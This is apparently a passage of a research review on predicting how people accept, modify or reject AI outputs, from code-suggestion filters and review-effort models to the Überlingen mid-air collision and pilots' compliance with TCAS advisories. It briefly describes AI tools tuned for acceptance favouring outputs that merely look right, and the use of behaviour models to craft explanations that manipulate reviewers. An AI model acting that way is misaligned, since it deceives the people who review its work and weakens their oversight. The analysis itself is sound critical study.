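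The filter was trained on 2,318 suggestions, of which developers had accepted 18.4 per cent. Its AUC was 0.726. It withheld suggestions only when the predicted chance of acceptance was 10 per cent or lower, because losing a useful suggestion seemed worse than showing a useless one. In the test data, this would have removed 41.6 per cent of the suggestions that developers rejected and 3.5 per cent of those they accepted. The best predictor was the share of recent suggestions that had been accepted. Developers were less likely to accept a suggestion when they were typing fast and steadily.

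After Al Awad and colleagues switched the filter on, it blocked 768 of 2,190 requests. Developers accepted 34.2 per cent of the remaining 1,422 suggestions, compared with 18.4 per cent before.

The filter cannot explain the whole increase. If developers would still have accepted 18.4 per cent of all 2,190 suggestions, they would have accepted about 403. Even if the filter had blocked none of these, the acceptance rate would have risen only to 28.3 per cent (403 of the 1,422 suggestions that passed the filter). The filter's error rates in the test data imply a rise to about 27 per cent, which accounts for just over half of the increase.

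Something else must therefore have changed. Perhaps developers had become used to the tool or were working on different tasks. Fewer interruptions may also have made them more willing to read the suggestions that did appear, which would be an indirect benefit of the filter. The study can't separate these explanations because it compared two periods without random assignment, and only nine people used the tool regularly. Al Awad and colleagues acknowledge both limits.

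### Predicting the effort of a review

A person planning her day may care more about how long it will take to decide on an output than about whether she will accept it. Pansuriya and colleagues used the same information to predict the number of review comments on a pull request and the time until maintainers merged it. They measured accuracy with R², the share of the variation between cases that a model explains. It is 0 for a model that does no better than always predicting the average, and 1 for a perfect model. R² was 0.20 for the number of comments and 0.12 for the time to merge. Predictions of the time to merge were off by 24 hours on average.

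The lengths of the title and description mattered most for predicting acceptance, while the number of lines and files changed mattered more for predicting effort. This makes sense, because a large change takes longer to read even if it is certain to be accepted. The time to merge also depends on whether a reviewer is free, which the pull request doesn't show.

Mozannar and colleagues had a similar result for single suggestions. Their best model for predicting how long a programmer would spend checking a suggestion had an R² of 0.13. They expected the time spent editing an accepted suggestion, or writing the code by hand, to be even harder to predict, and used neither.

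Without these times, it is hard to know what to do with a good forecast of acceptance. In Mozannar and colleagues' analysis, which builds on Horvitz's work on thresholds, a tool should hide a suggestion if the probability of acceptance is below:

*(checking time + waiting time) ÷ (writing time after a rejection − editing time after an acceptance)*

Suppose a programmer waits one second for a suggestion, takes three seconds to check it, and then spends ten seconds editing it if she accepts it or thirty seconds writing the code if she doesn't. The suggestion is worth showing if its chance of acceptance is above 4 ÷ 20, or 20 per cent. If checking takes nine seconds, the threshold rises to 50 per cent, so a suggestion with a 30 per cent chance of acceptance is worth showing only in the first case. Since the researchers could not predict the times for each suggestion, they aimed to hide only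 those that programmers were very likely to reject. In data from 535 programmers, they could have hidden a quarter of all suggestions, and programmers had rejected 95 per cent of those.

Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, seem at first to contradict these results. They used 33,707 pull requests by agents, also from AIDev, and predicted at submission which would be in the top fifth by number of reviews and comments. Their model, trained on earlier pull requests and tested on later ones, had an AUC of 0.96.

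Most of that performance came from size, since the number of changed lines alone had an AUC of 0.93. On projects outside the training data, the model's AUC fell to 0.83 and the AUC of size alone fell to 0.65. These results are still considerably better than chance, so a maintainer can learn something useful about effort in advance.

Dao and colleagues needed only to separate the demanding pull requests from the rest, while Pansuriya and colleagues tried to predict the number of comments. A maintainer can be fairly sure that a change to 60 files will need more discussion than a change to one, without knowing whether it will attract eight comments or forty. A few pull requests with very long discussions can also greatly reduce R².

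Part of Dao and colleagues' task may have been easy because many of the pull requests had no discussion. Maintainers merged 28.3 per cent of them in under a minute, which leaves little time for comments. The measure also counts comments rather than time spent reviewing, so a reviewer who reads silently for an hour and approves adds very little to the score.

A model with a high AUC can also give mostly false warnings. Among pull requests that changed fewer than 51 lines, the model's AUC was 0.96. But only 3.5 per cent of the fifth it ranked as most demanding were actually demanding, because hardly any small pull requests were. Among pull requests that changed 124 to 324 lines, about half of the model's warnings were right, compared with a third of warnings based on size alone.

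The demanding pull requests that the model missed tended to be small and look safe. They stalled because the agent couldn't handle a reviewer's feedback, such as a request based on taste, and the size of a change doesn't predict that problem.

### Modification as a separate outcome

None of these models predicts modification. Pansuriya and colleagues treat a pull request that maintainers merged after rewriting half of it the same as one they merged unchanged. Jiang and colleagues had records of how developers changed suggestions after accepting them, but used these only as a possible predictor of later acceptances, and found no significant difference. Dao and colleagues come closest, because reviewers often use comments to ask for changes, but a long discussion can also end in a rejection or a merge without changes.

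Research outside software has a similar gap. *Decoding AI's Nudge* (2024) models a person who makes a decision, sees an AI system's recommendation and then makes a final decision. This design can show whether she changed her mind, but each decision is a choice between two answers, so she can't use just part of the recommendation.

Peralta and colleagues' pull requests were harder to predict when modification counted as a separate outcome. The difference is larger for 567 pull requests written with Claude Code, according to figures that Pansuriya and colleagues cite from Watanabe and colleagues. Maintainers merged 83.8 per cent of them, so always predicting "merged" is right that often. Of the merged pull requests, 54.9 per cent were merged without further changes. This means that about 46 per cent of all the pull requests were accepted unchanged, 38 per cent were modified and 16 per cent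 were rejected. With these three outcomes, always predicting the most common one, "accepted unchanged", is right only 46 per cent of the time, and the entropy of the outcome rises from 0.64 to 1.47 bits.

This also matters for planning, because by these figures nearly half of the pull requests that are merged will need more work first. A forecast that a pull request has an 84 per cent chance of being merged does not account for that work.

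### What a filter trained on acceptance selects for

A company can use an accurate forecast of acceptance to hide the outputs reviewers would reject. This saves reviewers time, but it doesn't necessarily improve the outputs they accept.

Suppose that reviewers would treat 1,000 outputs as follows.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Output is correct | 600 | 100 |
| Output is wrong | 100 | 200 |

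A filter that predicts these decisions perfectly shows reviewers the 700 outputs in the first column and hides the other 300. The acceptance rate rises from 70 to 100 per cent, and reviewers no longer spend time on the 200 wrong outputs they would have rejected. But they still accept the same 100 wrong outputs, and nobody can reconsider the 100 correct ones they would have rejected. A manager who judged the tool by its acceptance rate would think it had become perfect, although one in seven of the outputs in use is wrong.

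The harm could be greater if the company also used acceptance to decide what the tool produces. The easiest way to raise acceptance may be to produce outputs that look right or take little effort to review. Mozannar and colleagues considered using acceptance to choose between suggestions and found that this can lower their quality. It can also favour fragments over complete code. A programmer may well accept a short, obvious fragment more readily than a whole function, although a correct function would save her more work.

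Filters can also reinforce their own mistakes. Jiang and colleagues' model and Al Awad and colleagues' filter both rely heavily on the person's recent acceptances. If a developer rejects several suggestions on a bad morning, the filter may hide the next ones, including some she would have wanted. She can't accept a suggestion she never sees, so her record doesn't improve and the filter gets no evidence it was wrong. A simple precaution is to show a small random sample of the outputs the filter would hide and record what people do with them.

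Dao and colleagues suggest using forecasts of effort more strictly, by quickly rejecting complex pull requests that come without a plan. If a fifth of new pull requests are demanding and the model flags a fifth, it catches 69 per cent of the demanding ones, and 31 per cent of the ones it flags are not demanding. Dao and colleagues recognise that this rule could penalise large changes that are necessary, and propose exempting those linked to a known issue.

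Someone could also use forecasts to influence the reviewer. *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) models how a person's decision depends on the task, the AI system's recommendation and the accompanying explanation. As the title suggests, someone with such a model could choose the explanation most likely to produce the decision they want, right or wrong.

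### Predicting errors and the amount of review they require

An alternative is to predict whether an output is correct and send only the doubtful ones to a person. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much human review an AI system needs under such a policy to reach a target level of reliability. It tests 16 systems on 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether someone in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each system gives one of four verdicts and a confidence percentage. The policy accepts a verdict without review if the stated confidence is above a threshold, and otherwise sends it to a clinician.

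The reliability of the whole arrangement is:

*R = c × a + (1 − c) × h*

Here c is the share of verdicts that the policy accepts without review, a is the share of those accepted verdicts that are correct, and h is the share of reviewed cases that the clinician gets right. Chatrath and colleagues chose each system's threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. A system qualified only if its estimated reliability was still at least 76 per cent after allowing for sampling error.

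Two of the systems were almost equally accurate on their own, but one needed about a third more review.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts with no review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| AUC of stated confidence for predicting a correct verdict | 0.601 | 0.681 |
| Cases sent for review | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Estimated reliability with review | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Lowest clinician success rate at which the system qualifies | 80.5% | 67.7% |

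Sonnet 5 needed less review because its confidence better indicated which of its verdicts were wrong. The formula implies that about 84 per cent of its unreviewed verdicts were correct, compared with 78 per cent for GPT-5.4. If the clinicians had reviewed the same number of Sonnet 5's cases at random, reliability would have been about 78 per cent, so selecting cases by confidence added roughly eight percentage points. For GPT-5.4, it added only about three. Across all 16 systems, accuracy was almost unrelated to how well confidence separated right verdicts from wrong ones.

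The comparison depends partly on how many different confidence values a system uses. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five, and the only threshold that met the target sent every case for review. Qwen 3.7 Plus had the highest AUC, 0.711, but needed review for 61.9 per cent of cases because the nearest available threshold was much stricter than necessary. MiniMax-M3 was equally accurate on its own and had a lower AUC, but needed review for only 33.9 per cent of cases. Chatrath and colleagues therefore advise comparing systems over a range of targets. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 might differ at another target.

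READY also doesn't predict what a reviewer will decide. No clinician reviewed the cases in this test, and READY assumes that clinicians would get 90 per cent of them right. If the true figure were 70 per cent, Sonnet 5 would still qualify and GPT-5.4 would not. The 90 per cent figure may be too high, because cases in which the system has little confidence are probably harder for people too.

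## Accident reports and operators' own accounts

The system that keeps airliners from colliding is designed on the assumption that pilots will follow its advice every time, within seconds. This is a stronger assumption about people than the one behind READY. On the night of 1 July 2002, one crew followed the advice and another did the opposite. Their aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, and all 71 people on the two aircraft died.

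The system, called TCAS (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System), exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and calculates how soon each one will be at its closest. *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, describes the steps. Above 20,000 feet, the crew hears "traffic, traffic" when the closest point is 48 seconds away, and should look for the other aircraft without manoeuvring. At 35 seconds, the crew receives a resolution advisory, such as "climb, climb". If both aircraft have TCAS, the two computers coordinate their advice so that one crew climbs and the other descends. In both of the aircraft that collided, the pilots had to fly the manoeuvre themselves, so they decided whether to follow the advice.

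### The Überlingen collision

A Tupolev 154 was carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing 757 was carrying cargo and two pilots to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet, on courses that crossed at right angles. The controller in Zurich was working alone and moving between two screens to deal with a late arrival at another airport. Maintenance had disabled his visual conflict warning. It had also disabled his direct phone lines, so a controller in Karlsruhe who saw the danger two minutes ahead could not reach him.

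Germany's Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Investigation (BFU) reconstructed the last minute from flight recorders, radio recordings and the memory of the Tupolev's TCAS computer. The table is based on the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

| Seconds before the collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | Controller tells the crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet | |
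| 36 | Crew starts to descend; TCAS: "climb, climb" | TCAS: "descend, descend" |
| 34 | | Captain switches off the autopilot and descends |
| 29 | Controller repeats the instruction | |
| 22 | | TCAS: "increase descent"; captain complies |
| 13 | | Crew reports a "TCAS descent" by radio |
| 8 | TCAS: "increase climb"; crew continues to descend | |

The Tupolev's crew noticed the advice. A copilot with no duties on that flight pointed out that the TCAS advisory was to climb, and the instructor, who was in command, replied that the controller was guiding them down. Six seconds after the advisory, the pilot flying pulled the control column back, which stopped the descent from getting steeper. He pushed it forward again after the controller repeated his instruction to descend.

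Either instruction alone would probably have prevented the collision. The next table gives rough vertical distances between the aircraft at the moment their paths crossed. These are based on the assumption that a crew following its first advisory would have climbed or descended about 700 feet by then, and on the Tupolev's actual descent of about 1,100 feet.

| | Tupolev climbs | Tupolev descends |
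|---|---|---|
| **Boeing stays level** | 700 feet | 1,100 feet |
| **Boeing descends** | 1,400 feet | Collision |

The controller's plan was for the Tupolev to descend while the Boeing stayed level, and BFU agrees that this would have worked if TCAS had not intervened. TCAS told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. Each crew's safety therefore depended on which plan the other crew accepted, and neither knew what the other had decided. Climbing was the better choice for a Tupolev captain who knew that TCAS normally gives the other aircraft the opposite advice, because it was safe whether the Boeing descended or stayed level.

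The Boeing's crew made matters worse by complying with TCAS. The Tupolev had begun to descend faster, and when the Boeing's captain followed the second advisory and steepened his own descent, the difference in height shrank. TCAS can reverse its advice when a crew goes the wrong way, but only if, among other conditions, the aircraft are already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. These two were descending at almost the same rate, less than 100 feet apart, so neither computer reversed its advice. These conditions exist to prevent frequent reversals, which would make crews trust the system less.

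Once the controller saw the Tupolev descending, he expected no further conflict and turned to his other screen. His radar picture refreshed only every 12 seconds and did not yet show that the Boeing was descending too. The Boeing's crew reported their descent as soon as the frequency was free, but another aircraft called at the same moment and he did not hear them.

### What the rules said, and what changed

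The written rules did not settle whether pilots should follow TCAS or the controller when the two conflicted. The Tupolev's flight manual prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS advisory, but it also ranked following the controller's instructions among the most important ways to avoid a collision. The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a "backup" to air traffic control. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets the international standards, told pilots that its procedures should not stop them from using their best judgement. The Boeing operator's manuals were clearer, but they still left the final decision to the captain.

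According to the FAA, the investigators concluded that both crews were following the procedures they had learned in their own training. Someone who knew the two manuals could therefore have predicted the crews' responses better than someone who knew only what TCAS had advised. The order of events also mattered. The BFU believes the Tupolev's crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first, which he did only seven seconds before the advisory.

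In hindsight, the instructor should have climbed. But a controller had urgently told him to descend, mentioned the conflicting traffic, and then repeated the instruction. The controller also told him that the other aircraft was to his right, when it was to his left. BFU says it is understandable that he thought his decision was correct.

Three months after the collision, BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow TCAS advisories even when a controller says otherwise. In 2004 it added that pilots should never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to an advisory, and that aircraft should send advisories automatically to controllers. *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, on the pilots' website Code7700, says that ICAO now gives TCAS priority over the controller.

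A rule like this makes the reviewer's decision more predictable by leaving her little to decide, but it also gives her less freedom to reject wrong advice. BFU justifies the rule on the grounds that a pilot has no better basis for a decision than TCAS does. That seems right for two aircraft closing at about 710 knots in the dark, when the pilots could not have judged the distance by eye until the last few seconds. BFU still allowed an exception where following the advisory would endanger the aircraft.

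### How often pilots follow the advice

The Überlingen collision shows that rejecting an advisory can be disastrous, but not how often crews reject advisories. Investigators write long reports about collisions, not about the many encounters that end safely, so finding the rejection rate requires counting all advisories.

Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) examined how pilots respond to resolution advisories in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, a study for Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic management in Europe. They used twelve months of radar data from the busiest European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours. At least one aircraft received a resolution advisory in 1,084 encounters. Only one aircraft received an advisory in 912 of them, so the mutual dependence seen at Überlingen could arise only in the other 172.

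Pilots did not correctly follow a substantial number of the 1,176 advisories examined. In the worst cases, about a third of responses were correct. Airline pilots generally did better than those flying cargo, military or business aircraft, but the type of aircraft made no significant difference. When pilots followed the advice correctly, the aircraft passed further apart vertically, so compliance improved safety.

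Summaries of Eurocontrol's research give a confusing range of figures:

- Fortune (2015) reported on an earlier study, in which about 25 per cent of pilots failed to take the correct action after a first warning and 36 per cent after a follow-up.
- Airbus says that pilots do not follow advisories correctly in more than 40 per cent of cases.
- IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations, says that pilots followed 38 per cent correctly and manoeuvred in the opposite direction in 34 per cent.
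- FlightGlobal, an aviation news service, says that correct responses to "climb" and "descend" advisories never exceeded 30 per cent, and that opposite reactions reached 22 per cent.

Part of the variation comes from how researchers measure compliance. A pilot who is descending when TCAS issues a climb advisory needs a few seconds to reverse, and a radar reading taken too early will show the aircraft still descending. Michalski and Drozdowski therefore added a second method that allows for the aircraft's initial movement, the pilot's reaction time and the limits on acceleration. They also corrected some of the data between editions, so the summaries may be based on different versions.

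Some incorrect responses also modify the advice rather than reject it. FlightGlobal reports that about half of pilots did not reach the required vertical speed after a "climb" or "descend" advisory. A pilot who climbs at 1,000 feet a minute instead of 1,500 has in effect modified the advice. On IFATCA's figures, 38 per cent of pilots accepted the advice, 34 per cent did the opposite, and the remaining 28 per cent presumably did too little, too much or nothing. The entropy of those three outcomes is 1.57 bits, against a maximum of 1.58. If the figures are right, someone who knew only these base rates would be almost as uncertain about a pilot's response as if all three outcomes were equally likely, even though the system depends on pilots accepting its advice.

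Mid-air collisions like the one at Überlingen are far rarer than those figures might suggest. If the two crews in an encounter responded independently, one would follow its advisory and the other would do the opposite in about 44 of the 172 encounters where both received advisories (about 26 per cent). Most of these aircraft would probably have missed each other anyway, and some of the "opposite" responses were probably only slow.

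This helps explain how poor compliance can persist. A pilot who ignores an advisory will nearly always land safely, and may conclude that ignoring it was right. Pilots also get little practice at responding. The radar data contain about one initial advisory for every 7,000 flight hours, and the Boeing's captain had flown 851 hours in the year before the accident. A pilot flying that much would receive one about every eight years.

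A few crews never receive the advice. Michalski and Drozdowski found that every day a fairly low number of aircraft flew with TCAS out of service or set to give only traffic warnings. A count of responses to advisories leaves these flights out.

### Why pilots do not comply

Radar shows what an aircraft did but not why, and Michalski and Drozdowski say that the reasons need separate research. Eurocontrol had already asked pilots in an anonymous survey for its *Network Manager Operational Safety Study* (2017). According to Michalski and Drozdowski, a significant number admitted that pilots often do not follow advisories. Pilots have little to gain from admitting this, so it is more believable than a claim that they always comply.

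Training is one likely reason. The *TCAS RA Survey*, a summary of the Eurocontrol research, says that pilots train for the more demanding advisories, such as climbing or descending through the other aircraft's altitude, only about 30 per cent of the time. It also says that about 5 per cent of pilots involved in non-compliance reported no TCAS training in the previous five years. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the pilots who complied also had no recent training. Even if lack of training caused all of those cases, it would not explain the other 95 per cent.

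The Tupolev's crew had taken a TCAS course and passed the test, but they had never practised in a simulator, and their airline said its pilots had not encountered a real TCAS event. The Boeing crew had trained in a simulator, but not with an advisory that contradicted a controller. The manufacturer's guide, as quoted by BFU, lists reluctance to depart from a controller's clearance and fear of questions from the authorities afterwards as other reasons for hesitating. A pilot may also think she can see the other aircraft and avoid it herself, which the German rules allowed at the time of the collision.

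Some remedies reduce the need for the pilot to decide well under pressure. Airbus describes one function that reduces the number of advisories in crowded airspace and another that uses the autopilot and flight director to help crews follow the rest. If the autopilot flies the manoeuvre unless the pilot intervenes, management by consent becomes management by exception, and a pilot who freezes will accept the advice instead of rejecting it. Airlines can also use their own flight data to check compliance, and IATA, the airlines' trade association, planned to add an indicator based on Eurocontrol's second method to its shared system in 2025.

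### Letting a wrong interpretation stand

The opposite mistake is to accept a machine's error. In January 1992, an Airbus A320 crashed several miles short of the runway at Strasbourg. Olson explains that the crew had tried to program a descent at an angle of about three degrees, but the autopilot was in a different mode, in which the same input set a descent of 3,300 feet a minute. At a typical approach speed of 140 knots, a three-degree descent is about 740 feet a minute, so the aircraft was losing height more than four times as fast as the crew intended.

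The autopilot worked as designed, and the number would have been right in the other mode. A crew that checked only the number they had entered would have found nothing wrong. Olson notes that mode errors often happen because the display that shows the active mode doesn't attract the pilot's attention. In Olson and Sarter's 2001 experiment, pilots similarly checked the changes they expected and missed others, including the deleted altitude restrictions.

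Operators can notice a problem and try to reject what the automation is doing, yet still fail to stop it. In April 1994, the copilot of an Airbus A300 approaching Nagoya in Japan accidentally engaged the mode for abandoning a landing. The autopilot commanded a climb while the pilots tried to continue the approach. They could tell that something was wrong but did not work out what. They pushed against the controls, but on that aircraft this did not disconnect the autopilot. The aircraft pitched up steeply, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people.

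Olson's summaries are much shorter than a full accident report, and they don't show what either crew was thinking. They also can't show how common such mistakes are, because a crew that notices the wrong mode and corrects it seldom appears in an accident study. More broadly, Olson reports that automation has reduced pilots' incorrect control actions and increased their failures to act when they should.

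### What operators say they want

In *Automation management strategies pilot preferences and operational experiences*, a survey by Olson and Sarter, 206 airline pilots compared management by consent, in which the automation waits for the pilot's approval, with management by exception and full automation. They strongly preferred management by consent, most often citing control as the reason. Their preference shifted towards management by exception when time was short, the workload was high or the task was not very critical.

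Those exceptions fit the rule for when an output is worth checking, since a busy pilot has less attention to spare for checks and a mistake in a minor task does less harm. TCAS is an awkward case under the pilots' own criteria, because the very short time is a reason to skip the check and the critical task is a reason to make it.

Users of coding agents seem to make a similar trade when they switch off permission requests. There are a great many commands and most are routine, roughly the conditions in which pilots were also willing to give up consent. The comparison is loose, since the pilots were stating a preference and the programmers were changing a setting they use every day.

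In the 2001 experiment, pilots who could withhold consent still often approved actions they would not have wanted, especially under time pressure. In the conditions where pilots said they preferred management by exception, it might therefore reduce their protection less than they would expect.

In the same survey, 78.2 per cent of pilots said automation had surprised them at some point. This shows that surprises are widespread but not how often they happen, because a pilot surprised once in twenty years counts the same as one surprised every month.

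Operators may also be wrong about why they accepted or rejected an output. Some AI users in Dissanayake and colleagues' interviews misjudged how well they were checking, and the programmers in METR's first trial misjudged how AI affected their speed.

Even when an operator gives a reason at the time, investigators may not be able to determine why he made the decision. The Tupolev's cockpit recorder captured the instructor's explanation, "He is guiding us down", seconds after the advisory and before he could have known the outcome. BFU still considered that he might have had great confidence in controllers, doubted that TCAS gave him the authority to depart from an instruction, or not known that the other aircraft would receive the opposite advice. The investigators could not tell which of these was true, or whether it was a combination.
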